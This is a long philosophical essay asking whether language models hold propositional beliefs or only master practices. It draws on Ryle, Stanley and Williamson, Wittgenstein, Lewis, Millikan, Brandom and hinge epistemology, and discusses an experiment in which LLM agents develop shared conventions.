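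If a user pastes A, B and C into a prompt and the model writes Z, the model has made the inference that the Tortoise refuses to make. Adding D to the prompt would only give the model another premise, so something in the network other than a listed premise has to do the inferring. Carroll's puzzle only rules out a mind made entirely of accepted propositions, so a defender of the belief view can accept this and say that a model has many stored beliefs and some ability to reason from them.

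### Using a proposition without considering it

Most critics of the regress attack its third premise. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leave a room by turning the knob and pushing the door without saying, even to themselves, that this is how the door opens, yet they still use their knowledge of that fact. If so, people can act on a proposition without first considering it, and the regress never starts.

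Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) also limit the first premise to intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ryle's example of a clumsy man and a clown who both tumble. Only the clown tumbles on purpose and uses his knowledge of how to tumble. Considering a proposition is often unintentional, like the clumsy man's fall. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light doesn't set out to think about the light.

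Ryle's defenders have tried to rebuild the regress argument without the premise about considering propositions. In one version, using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Intellectualists answer that using a fact may be more like a reflex than an action. They add that if using knowledge of facts always required further know-how, using know-how might too, and Ryle's own view would then face a regress.

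Brian Weatherson's version (2017) is harder to answer. He observes that remembering to check the blind spot while reversing a car can be intelligent without being intentional. Bringing the right fact to mind at the right moment can be intelligent in the same way, so an intellectualist has to explain that intelligence by yet another known fact. One reply is that the driver's remembering is only evidence of her know-how, which needn't guide it. This seems weak, because most people would say she remembered to look *because* she knew how to drive.

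Some intellectualists say that a person who has never studied logic knows its rules "implicitly". Ryle calls this a "shuffle", because somebody could have the implicit knowledge and still reason like a fool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* holds that appealing to mental representations in this dispute begs the question against him. That objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can search the network for such representations instead of assuming that they exist.

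Ginet's example fits a network well. When a model predicts the next token, whatever its parameters contain takes effect as the network computes, without the model first looking up a sentence and thinking it over. A proposition stored in the parameters would work like the knowledge of how the door opens, so the regress argument gives no reason to deny that it is there. The argument has more force for models that write out their reasoning. A model may write "keep it short and thank him" before it drafts a letter, but turning that note into a good letter takes an ability that the note does not supply.

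### Drill and training

Ryle did not think every reliable performance shows know-how. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we credit the people responsible for them. He contrasts habits, which come from drill, with intelligent capacities, which come from training. Recruits learn to slope arms by repeating the motions until they can do them in their sleep. Map-reading cannot be done by rote. An instructor teaches it with examples and criticism, and the soldier gradually learns to judge his own work.

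When somebody acts from habit, each performance copies the one before, whereas a skilled mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing, avoids repeating mistakes, and keeps using any trick that works. We can't tell from one performance whether it shows skill, since a parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck, Ryle would look at the soldier's next few shots, especially if the wind got up or the target moved.

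*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) draws on Ryle to ask whether language models resemble a child reciting the multiplication table. It concludes that they do have "intellectual powers" in his sense. But a model, like a person, can exercise such powers in some tasks and recite in others. When a model answers "seven times eight" with "fifty-six", it may well be reciting as the child does. The answer is always the same, and the problem is common enough in print that the model need not calculate anything.

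The letter of condolence is a better candidate for an intelligent capacity. Suppose the user says that she and her father hadn't spoken for years and that her colleague knows this. The assistant takes out the line about how much the memory of the garden meant, thanks the colleague more plainly, and avoids the same mistake in a second letter to an aunt. The assistant had no standard response to repeat, and correcting the first letter improved the second, so by Ryle's test its performance looks more like the mountaineer's than the seal's.

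The improvement doesn't last, though. Ryle says that a skilled agent is still learning, but the model's parameters stay fixed. Without a stored record of the conversation, the model will give the next user the same line about the garden. A mountaineer with severe amnesia would be in much the same position, able to climb skilfully but not to improve from one day to the next.

A critic could also credit the developers for this responsiveness, since they rewarded it, just as we credit the seal's trainer. But the soldier had an instructor too, and he differs from the seal because he becomes "a judge of his own performance". So it would be more revealing if the assistant noticed, before anyone complained, that its letter was too warm for an estranged daughter.

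People can pick up skills without anyone explaining the rules to them, so pretraining may not be pure drill, even though it consists of billions of small corrections. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they reject. He may never be able to state the rules, but if he makes legal moves and protests at illegal ones, he knows how to play.

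### "Knows how to" as an embedded question

Philosophers mostly sided with Ryle until Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, also questioned whether there are really two types of knowledge here. Stanley and Williamson's main argument is about grammar. The sentence "Mary knows where her piano is" contains the question of where her piano is, and it is true if she knows a proposition that answers it. "Mary knows what to do in an emergency" works the same way. So "Mary knows how to play the piano" should be true if she knows an answer to the question of how she could play it. One answer is enough, just as somebody with a single recipe knows how to make pasta. This gives the following analysis, where Φ stands for any activity:

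S knows how to Φ if and only if, for some way w of Φ-ing, S knows that w is a way for S to Φ.

This condition is too easy to satisfy. If a swimming instructor points at someone doing the crawl and says "that is a way you could swim", the learner may believe her and be right, but he still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add another condition. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes a passage in which they say that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle only if she grasps the relevant proposition "under a practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. For example, a man might think of the same woman both as his boss and as the stranger in a photograph. The learner thinks of the crawl as what that person is doing, whereas a swimmer thinks of it in a way that lets her do it.

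Many critics find practical modes of presentation obscure or suspect that they are know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that they cannot save the intellectualist analysis. In his view, if a person had to be able to swim before she could think of a stroke as "this way" of swimming, intellectualists could no longer say that knowing how to swim consists in knowing "this is a way for me to swim".

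Carlotta Pavese (2015) tries to explain practical thinking by modeling it on computer programs. A program breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already carry out. On her account, a person represents swimming practically when they represent it through instructions they can follow in full. This explains why the learner at the poolside doesn't know how to swim, since he can't yet follow all the instructions. The account also makes practical thinking much less mysterious, though critics will say that it assumes the abilities they wanted explained.

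Pavese's idea is easy to apply to a neural network, which carries out complex tasks through simpler operations. But a pocket calculator also runs a program for multiplication, and few people would say that it *knows* a proposition about how to multiply. For an intellectualist, a model that knows how to do a task must have propositional knowledge as well as a program. The model need not be able to state that knowledge. Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can only show how he fights left-handers and say "this is the way".

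The argument from grammar also depends partly on English. In French, "Marie sait nager" ("Marie knows how to swim") has no word for "how", and Russian has a verb for this sort of knowledge that never takes a question or a that-clause. Stanley replies that the French sentence contains an unspoken "how". Another defence, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the analysis applies to the foreign sentences too if they are true in the same circumstances as the English one. Even so, it would be odd if whether a model had beliefs depended on the grammar of the language of the question.

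### Know-how without knowledge or belief

Yuri Cath (2011) describes a man, Charlie, who wants to change a light bulb but knows almost nothing about light fittings. He consults *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, whose disgruntled author has filled it with misleading instructions. By luck, the page about light bulbs is correct. Cath thinks Charlie now knows how to change a bulb. But philosophers generally deny that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true by luck, so Charlie would have know-how without the propositional knowledge that intellectualism requires.

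Stanley replies that we often ignore luck when we say that somebody knows an answer. If a teacher gives each child a slip of paper with a different city on it, and one child gets "Vienna", it seems true that this child knows the capital of Austria. In any case, Charlie believes the instructions, so he is not an example of someone who has a skill without a belief.

Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson (2016) give a better example for that purpose. When people catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it during its flight. They know how to catch, and these jumps are part of how they do it, but they believe they watch the ball the whole time. Intellectualists can answer that a player may have a true belief about her method alongside the false one. They can also adopt an undemanding theory of belief, such as Robert Stalnaker's. On his account, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that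 would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. A player who wants to catch the ball and reliably moves her eyes this way would then believe, in effect, that moving them this way is a way to catch it.

That reply makes intellectualism easier to defend but less interesting. If belief requires so little, a model with the right dispositions might believe that short, warm sentences are a way to answer condolences, in which case the practice-only view would be false. But this belief would add almost nothing to the skill the model already has on the practice-only view. Stalnaker's account of belief also involves desires, so a model would need something like them.

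Other critics of intellectualism cite the patient HM, who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery for epilepsy. Over ten trials he still improved at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he retained no new facts about the task. Intellectualists respond that he needed some facts to use the skill, since researchers had to tell him what the task was at the start of each trial and he couldn't perform it intentionally until they did.

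### What intellectualism would mean for language models

If intellectualism is true, there is a short argument against the practice-only view:

1. A language model knows how to answer letters of condolence.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition about how to do it.
3. Whoever knows a proposition believes it.
4. So the model has a propositional belief.

Few philosophers dispute that knowing something implies believing it, so a defender of the practice-only view must either reject intellectualism or deny that models have know-how. Rejecting intellectualism seems the better choice, because there are serious objections to it, whereas someone who denies that models have know-how will struggle to explain what it means to master a practice.

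The belief in this conclusion is that such-and-such is a way for the model to answer these letters. This is a belief about a *method*, which is very different from believing that Paris is the capital of France. The two kinds of belief are closer when the question is one of fact. To know how to answer "What is the capital of France?" correctly, a model would have to know that saying "Paris" is a way to do so. Anyone who knows this and understands the question can work out that Paris is the capital. But a pupil who doesn't speak her teacher's language could learn that "Paris" is marked correct without understanding the question. A defender of the belief view would still have to show that the model, unlike this pupil, understands the question.

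The proposition that *w* is a way for *S* to Φ is also about *S*, the knower, so an intellectualist has to say who *S* is when the Assistant writes a letter. *S* might be the network, which can also write in the voice of someone bad at writing condolences, or the Assistant itself.

Rejecting intellectualism doesn't show that models lack beliefs. Ryle thought people had plenty of beliefs, which he explained as dispositions. A skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle has doubts. Ryle, like other dispositionalists, would have little reason to deny that a model had a belief about Paris if it always used the fact correctly.

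Ryle argues that even knowing a fact requires know-how. He imagines that he can still recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out how far the village of Nettlebed is from Oxford when somebody tells him its distance from Henley. He would then have only the "museum-possession" of the fact. Experiments would have to show how often models can state a fact but fail to use it. If a model can use the fact, though, Ryle would count that skill as part of knowing it. So someone who thinks models acquire only practices can borrow Ryle's account of skill, but needs a different account of belief.

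### Acting intentionally

Another argument for intellectualism, which does not depend on grammar, begins with an example from Katherine Hawley (2003). Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps the cigarette packet without noticing, which he can't stand. She annoys him every time she tries, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him. The usual explanation is that she can't do it intentionally. Hawley and others conclude that knowing how to do something goes together with being able to do it intentionally.

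According to many theories of intentional action, a person who acts intentionally has a plan, which includes a belief that doing one thing will achieve another. Some philosophers require knowledge, not just belief. John Gibbons, for example, argues that somebody who cuts the right wire by luck hasn't intentionally defused the bomb. On these views, anyone who uses know-how in acting intentionally has at least one belief about how to do what she is doing.

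This creates another problem for the practice-only view. If a model writes its letters intentionally, it has beliefs about how to write them, and if it can't do anything intentionally, it has no know-how. Kieran Setiya (2012) gives a possible counterexample to the claim about belief. A man who has recovered from paralysis may clench his fist intentionally without believing that he can. Pavese answers that the man may be confident enough that he can, and that this confidence could even amount to knowledge. Setiya's example is also of a basic action, one that a person performs without doing something else as a means to it. Writing a letter of condolence isn't a basic action, because the writer comforts or thanks someone by choosing what to mention.

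It is unclear whether models do anything intentionally. Suppose an assistant tries to comfort the bereaved user with practical advice, she says this is making her feel worse, and the assistant asks about her father instead. The assistant seems to have an aim and to change its means when the first one fails, but training might have produced the same replies without any aim. A model could even be like Susie, if what actually comforted the user was getting an answer at three in the morning.

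Ryle would probably accept that know-how and intentional action go together but deny that the action needs a separate belief about the means. He says that a clown who trips on purpose is doing one thing, not planning a trip and then tripping. The clown's purpose shows in how he trips, after much rehearsal, at the perfect moment, and where the children can see him. This may be the best defense of the practice-only view. But it is hard to explain why the clown trips *there* without saying that he believes the children can see him. It is just as hard to explain why a model leaves jokes out of this letter and puts them in the next office birthday card without saying that it believes the user's father has died. A defender of the practice-only view would have to say that the model responds to the words about the death without believing anything about it.

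## What it takes to follow a convention or take part in a practice

Anyone who thinks that language models master practices without believing anything needs an account of mastery that doesn't include beliefs. The best-known philosophical definition of a convention doesn't meet this requirement, because it requires people to have beliefs about one another.

In Britain, the rule is to drive on the left. A fox trotting along the left side of the road fits the rule by accident. A milkman's horse keeps left because of the rule, since the rule was the milkman's reason for training it that way, but the horse does not know the rule. A visitor from Chicago who reminds herself to keep left at every roundabout uses the rule to decide where to steer. If Britain switched to driving on the right, as Sweden did in 1967, the visitor could change sides as soon as she read the news, but the horse would need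 retraining.

A language model differs from the fox because its training text came from people who were following rules. It is less clear whether it resembles the horse or the visitor. Suppose the bereaved user mentions that her family says "died", never "passed away", and the assistant writes "died" from then on. It has changed its behavior after being told a rule, as the visitor would. But the user also put the word "died" in the prompt, and words in a prompt can affect what a model writes even without an instruction to use them.

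*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tried to separate these effects in five models. In one condition, the models merely saw some rare bigrams, or pairs of symbols that seldom occur together. In another, the prompt described the same bigrams as the building blocks of a new language and included an instruction to write a story of about 20 sentences in it. Mere exposure had a detectable effect on every model, so the instruction was not the only influence. But every model except Llama wrote reliably different text when it had the instruction than when it had only seen the bigrams. People are also affected by what they have just read. A lawyer who has spent all day on contracts may write a stiff birthday card, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she can't follow advice to be informal.

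### The regress of interpretations

One way to describe the difference between the visitor and the horse is that only the visitor understands the rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) examines what such understanding could be. In his example, a teacher orders a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. He has taken the order to mean something like "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". If the teacher explains what she meant, the pupil can misinterpret the explanation too.

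Sections 198 to 202 of the book state the general problem. If following a rule meant acting on an interpretation of it, any conduct would fit the rule on some interpretation, so nothing would count as following it or breaking it. Adding another interpretation doesn't help, because that one needs interpreting too. Unlike Ryle's regress, which was about what a person must do before acting, this one is about what makes an action correct.

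Wittgenstein concludes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in how they act from case to case. For example, we go by a signpost because we have learned to react to it in a certain way. He anticipates the objection that this gives only the cause of our reaction, and answers that people go by signposts only where there is a custom of using them. He also argues that thinking you are following a rule is not the same as following it. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that following a rule means taking part in a practice in which people accept some applications as correct and reject others. They have to agree in how they act, judge and correct one another, as well as in their definitions.

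This answers the objection that language models' responses ultimately rest on trained reactions, however well they follow instructions. If Wittgenstein is right, the visitor's responses rest on trained reactions too. She has to take the word "left" in some way, and she can't consult a further rule every time. But he also thinks that following a rule requires a surrounding custom, and it is harder to say whether a model belongs to one. People wrote the text it learned from, rated its answers and now correct it in conversation, but they may only be using the model within their custom, as they use the milkman's horse, without it taking part.

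Saul Kripke (1982) found a sceptical argument in these passages. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers then fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Something should make it true that you have always meant addition by "plus", and not quaddition. On Kripke's reading, no fact about you alone does this, and other people count you as meaning addition if your answers agree with theirs often enough.

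Inspecting a network's weights would not refute Kripke's sceptic. If a network adds correctly up to twelve digits but gives wrong answers for longer numbers, it may be adding badly or computing a strange function perfectly. Kripke points out that what counts as a malfunction in a machine depends on what its designers intended. A model that reliably answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57 counts as adding by the community's standard. The sceptic's argument doesn't favour the practice-only view, though, because it is equally hard to say what makes a belief about addition a belief about addition.

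### Lewis on convention

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis tries to explain how conventions can exist without anyone having agreed to them. Language could not have begun with an agreement, because people would already have needed some language to make it. Lewis starts with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. If a telephone call cuts out, one person should ring back while the other waits. Guests want to dress as the other guests do, whether in dinner jackets or clown suits. Drivers on a two-lane road don't much care which side they use, provided everyone else uses the same one.

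Suppose two drivers are approaching each other, and each gets 1 point if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. If one driver thinks the other will keep left with probability *p*, she can expect *p* points from keeping left and 1 − *p* from keeping right. So she should keep left if *p* is more than one half. Nothing about the road or the car favours the left, so her choice depends only on what she expects the other driver to do.

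The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. Applied to British drivers, it makes keeping left a convention if and only if, whenever they meet on the road:

1. Everyone keeps left.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep left.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about who drives where. For example, they would all rather not collide.
4. Everyone prefers that all drivers keep left, provided that at least all but one do.
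5. Everyone would prefer that all drivers keep right, provided that at least all but one did.

The last clause makes the convention arbitrary, since keeping right would have worked just as well. Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He later allowed for occasional exceptions.

Clause 2 is about belief, and common knowledge adds beliefs about other people's beliefs. Without these beliefs, drivers might all keep left from habit, but the convention would no longer sustain itself as Lewis describes, with each person conforming because she expects the others to.

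Lewis's theory of language creates a further difficulty for the practice-only view. For Lewis, a language is a function from sentences to meanings, which a community adopts by convention (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*). On his account, a sentence can mean *p* in a community only if people who utter it ordinarily believe *p* and people who hear it ordinarily come to believe *p* (Speaks 2008, *Lewis on conventions and meaning*). A model that produced the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without believing it would therefore break the convention, even though its answer was right. The sentence could keep its meaning, since most speakers would still believe what they said, but the model would not have mastered the practice of stating facts as Lewis understands it.

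Many philosophers think Lewis asks too much of ordinary people. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that they speak by convention even though they don't know that any alternative exists. Moore (2013) also thinks Lewis overstates what participants must know, and argues that people can learn conventions by imitation. Burge's objection still leaves a role for belief, since the members of his society presumably expect their neighbours to speak their language.

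### Millikan on convention

Ruth Millikan's account of convention doesn't require such beliefs. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, she argues that a convention is a pattern that people reproduce partly because of precedent, and not just because it works better than the alternatives. People can follow it without reasoning about it, and it need not be a regularity. Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle where sending a thank-you note after a dinner party is still the convention, although few people do it any more. This case is difficult for Lewis's account, which requires a regularity, but not for Millikan's.

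On her account, keeping left is a convention because learners copy their instructors, who copied theirs, and learners would have copied keeping right just as readily. In a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a legal scholar notes that participants don't have to know what a convention is for. Enough of them have to comply that others have a pattern to copy. Patterns spread when they benefit the people who copy them, in a process resembling natural selection.

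A language model can clearly follow conventions in this sense. It writes "I'm so sorry for your loss" because people wrote it, and if people had settled on another phrase, the model would have learned that one. It calls the city "Paris" for the same reason. But precedent explains less about how a model answers new questions. If a user asks which of two French villages is nearer to Paris, and nobody has compared them in writing, the model has a precedent for how to phrase the answer but none for which village to name.

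A model can follow a convention in Lewis's sense only if it has beliefs. To follow one when writing the condolence reply, the assistant would have to expect the colleague to take a short reply as polite, prefer that the exchange go smoothly, and have some idea of what the colleague expects. The network's predictions are expectations of a sort, but they are about the next token, not the colleague. A defender of the belief view can say that the model also has expectations about people, but the practice-only view rules this out, so its defenders need an account such as Millikan's.

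### Conventions among interacting models

Models can also develop conventions among themselves. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put copies of a model into groups of 24 and repeatedly paired them at random. In each pairing, both agents chose a letter from the same list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own points and listed the choices and scores from its last five interactions. It described a two-player game and didn't mention a group.

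The experiment used three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Every group settled on a single letter, and all except those using Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by about round 15. Groups of 200 and groups that could choose any of the 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically no different from chance. By their third interaction, the estimated share had risen to 56.3 per cent because of how they responded to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q next in only 45 per cent. Differences like this accumulated until the group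 agreed on M more often than on Q.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of the group that such agents had to make up to get the rest to switch ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups gave up the less favoured letter without any such agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models were repeating what they had read about similar experiments. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat the same choice. They also objected that the simulation's code narrowed an agent's options after a match, which made later agreement more likely.

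Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that narrowing options after a match is a standard part of such games. They also pointed out that if agents had rigidly kept to their first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowing that such games usually end in agreement also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn an agreement. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) avoids the problem of data leakage by using agents with no prior language. These agents develop shared signals because a receiver acts correctly only if it responds appropriately to the sender's signal. The paper leaves open whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accordance with it, which it treats as a philosophical question that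 the structural facts don't settle.

The letter game does not show that its agents had the expectations Lewis requires. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked a set of models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every response was "one player". If the agents in the experiment saw the game the same way, they didn't know there was a group, so they can't have had common knowledge about it. They could still have had expectations about a single opponent. But a much simpler mathematical model, whose agents just store and discard words, reproduced how agreement grew over time. Since those agents have no beliefs, the growth of agreement doesn't show whether the language models had any.

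The agents' choices after a mismatch are a little more informative. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents switched letters 97 per cent of the time after a failed first interaction. Against a single opponent who also switches, this leads to another mismatch. An agent that expected its opponent to think as it did should have noticed this. But people certainly have beliefs about each other, and they make the same mistake when they meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

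### Turner's objection

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Stephen Turner doubts that a practice is a shared thing that newcomers acquire. He objects that similar conduct doesn't show that each person has a copy of the same hidden thing, though social theorists often speak as if it did. Two people may learn to write a consoling letter to a friend from different examples and rebukes, and end up with different habits that produce much the same letter. It is also unclear how a hidden thing could pass intact from one person to another, since learners observe only conduct.

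In the letter game, two groups that have both settled on M look the same, yet one may abandon it when a few agents defect, while the other may keep it even when half the group defects. Similarly, a model that writes a good condolence letter may not have acquired what the people who wrote such letters before it had. It may have a different set of habits, and the difference would show only in unusual cases.

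Followers of Wittgenstein can reply that sharing a practice means meeting the same public standards, whatever goes on inside each participant. This seems right, but it makes the practice-only view less informative. Saying that a model has mastered the practice of consoling people would then describe how well it writes without explaining how it does it. Turner's point also counts against careless arguments that models have beliefs, because a person and a model can both answer "Paris" without being in the same internal state.

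### Acting reliably and being answerable

A convention often seems to be something people *ought* to follow, and Gilbert objects that Lewis's definition leaves this out. Lewis replies that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against her own preferences and those of others, who will probably reproach her for it. Gilbert answers that a tendency isn't enough, since people could satisfy Lewis's definition without ever thinking anyone should conform.

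Norms are central to Robert Brandom's account of practices. Like Wittgenstein, he thinks that rules cannot depend on further rules forever. He also denies that regularities in behaviour can replace rules, because any finite stretch of conduct fits many regularities, and none of them determines which departures count as mistakes. In his view, norms are implicit in practice: people treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule. For example, a woman who tells a friend that the last train leaves at 23:10 commits herself to there being no train at midnight. The friend may ask how she knows, and may stop relying on her if she has no answer.

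*Asymmetric Communication* uses Brandom's account to argue that models do not keep score of commitments. It treats being answerable as a position in a practice, not an ability. To hold that position, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction and must bear the consequences when others stop trusting her. The paper says no behavioural test could show that a model meets this condition, but leaves open whether future institutions could put AI systems in such a position.

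Leighton gives models more credit in *Do LLMs Speak?*. He distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust to them, from norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise that norms bind her and to take responsibility for what she says. In one of his examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the town's replica Eiffel Tower. Leighton thinks this sort of adjustment is enough for a model to take part in linguistic practice.

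Leighton denies that a language model owns its claims. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises but may make the same mistake in the next conversation. It can also argue for an action in one conversation and against it in another, without any sense that it must reconcile them. Leighton doesn't think written reasoning or a stored memory changes this, because a model can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as something it must defend or withdraw.

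It is unclear how much these examples prove. Leighton says that the difference is conceptual and that better training won't remove it, but he also restricts his claim to current systems. Developers could build an assistant that checked each new claim against a record of its old ones and wrote to earlier users when it found an error. Leighton could reply that this assistant would still lack self-awareness, but his objection would then depend on self-awareness rather than on the assistant forgetting about Canberra.

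Acting reliably is different from being answerable. A pharmacist who keeps dispensing the wrong pills is still answerable for her mistakes, while an accurate kitchen scale is answerable for nothing. Having beliefs is also different from being answerable. A three-year-old can believe there are biscuits in the tin long before anyone holds her responsible for what she says about them. So a model might believe that Paris is the capital of France without being answerable for the claim. Leighton does not argue independently against this possibility, because he takes it as common ground that models have no beliefs.

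### The argument for the practice-only view

The strongest reason for denying that models have beliefs comes from how developers train them. Drawing partly on Shanahan, we can set out the argument as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a network only for continuing text as people would.
2. A network can do this without any state of holding something true.
3. Later stages of training change which continuations earn a reward, but they don't add a state of holding something true.
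4. We shouldn't credit a network with such a state if its training did not require one.
5. So language models master practices, including the practice of stating facts, without propositional beliefs.

The argument needs its fourth premise because the second and third show at most that models could work without beliefs. As it stands, the fourth premise comes close to the redescription fallacy, since training can produce states it doesn't require. A defender can weaken the premise to the claim that anyone who credits a model with beliefs needs further evidence for them.

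A defender of the belief view can answer the second premise by arguing that training a network to predict well favors tracking the truth. Suppose a travel writer on a train from Marseille to Paris says that she is about halfway there and is about to name the city outside her window. A network that represents the layout of France correctly will give "Lyon" a high probability, and it will also better predict accounts of thousands of other journeys. Storing the layout once takes less room than storing every journey separately. Because the writers describe the same country, their accounts tend to agree where they are right, while their mistakes vary more. Over a large body of text, a network can therefore often reduce its prediction errors by getting the facts right.

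The reply is that pretraining rewards truth only where it coincides with what people write. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the network has to predict their articles as well as those of their critics. An accurate map of France helps predict what writers will say, but so does a map of Narnia, and the network can use both without holding either to be true. Such maps may carry information without being beliefs, as tracks in the snow do.

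This rejoinder is more convincing for a bare network than for an assistant, because post-training favours truthful answers. It rewards the assistant for saying that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, however many articles say otherwise. An assistant that relies on France's geography when it plans a journey, and on Narnia's only when someone wants a story, behaves much as if it believed one map and not the other. This is a reason to doubt the third premise. To defend it, someone who holds the practice-only view would have to explain how the assistant could keep the two maps apart, even in tasks it wasn't trained on, using only habits about what to say in each kind of conversation.

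## Certainties that stand behind inquiry

An assistant that plans a journey to Paris takes it for granted that the city will still be there when the train arrives, though timetables don't mention this and travellers don't ask about it. Philosophers call this a background certainty, or a hinge, which people take for granted in inquiry and do not hold on the basis of evidence. They disagree about whether hinges are beliefs. If hinges are ways of acting instead, a language model might share them without believing anything, or it might be unable to share them because it acts so little.

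### Moore's hands

In *Proof of an External World* (1939), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore tried to prove that there is a world outside our minds by pointing to his hands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein* gives the proof in three lines:

1. Here is a hand.
2. If there is a hand here, there are external objects.
3. So there are external objects.

Moore insisted that he knew the first line was true. In an earlier paper he also claimed to know that the earth existed long before he was born. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein (1969) agrees that Moore couldn't seriously doubt these things, but denies that "I know" is the right way to describe his position. The book consists of notes from the last eighteen months of Wittgenstein's life. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) traces the notes to discussions with Norman Malcolm in Ithaca in 1949.

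Someone who says "I know" should be able to explain how she knows, and her grounds must be surer than the claim they support. Moore can only answer that he sees his hand, but that is ordinarily no more certain than the claim that he has a hand. The *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Wittgenstein and On Certainty* explains that Wittgenstein isn't satisfied with the reply that so much evidence supports Moore's truisms that nobody needs to give any. It also explains that he rejects Descartes's project of building knowledge on indubitable truths.

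Doubt can also undermine itself. A man who doubts that this is a hand ought to doubt that he knows what "hand" means, and then he can't state his doubt. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who keeps interrupting the lesson to ask whether things really exist and what the words mean. The pupil never learns enough to have a proper doubt about the subject.

In sections 341 to 343 of the book, Wittgenstein compares whatever is exempt from doubt to the hinges of a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He thinks we exempt some things from doubt because that is how inquiry works, not because we lack the time to check everything. A historian who asks whether Napoleon won at Austerlitz already takes for granted that the world existed in 1805.

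Wittgenstein's examples of certainties include "12 × 12 = 144", "this is a hand" and the claim that nobody has ever been on the Moon. The last became false with the first Moon landing in 1969, the same year *On Certainty* was published. Wittgenstein had allowed for such changes, comparing certainties to a riverbed, which guides the water but can itself shift over time.

### Belief, commitment or way of acting

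Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *The Animal in Epistemology*, argues that hinges are not propositions. A woman who is certain that she has a body shows it by eating, running and not trying to walk through walls. The sentence "I have a body" puts her certainty into words, but she never relied on the sentence. When she hands a numbered token to a cloakroom attendant, he looks at the number and fetches her coat. If she said "This is a token", he would wonder what was wrong with her, even though they both rely on it being a token.

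Moyal-Sharrock's main argument is a regress, like Ryle's against intellectualism. If every belief needed support from another belief, the reasons would never end, so they must end in something that isn't a belief. Michael Williams objects that whatever supports our beliefs must be consistent or inconsistent with them, and that only something with propositional content can be. Moyal-Sharrock answers that rules can bear logically on beliefs too. Nobody can judge that a blurred shape in a photograph is a hand without the rule that *this* is what we call a hand. She thinks all hinges are rules of this sort, neither true nor false.

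Moyal-Sharrock's answer works well for the meanings of words. It is less convincing for "the earth existed long before I was born", which looks like a plain truth. She says that the same sentence can express a rule in one use and a factual claim in another. But if a geologist finds a rock three billion years old, it follows that the earth is older than anyone alive, and this seems to be what everyone had been taking for granted.

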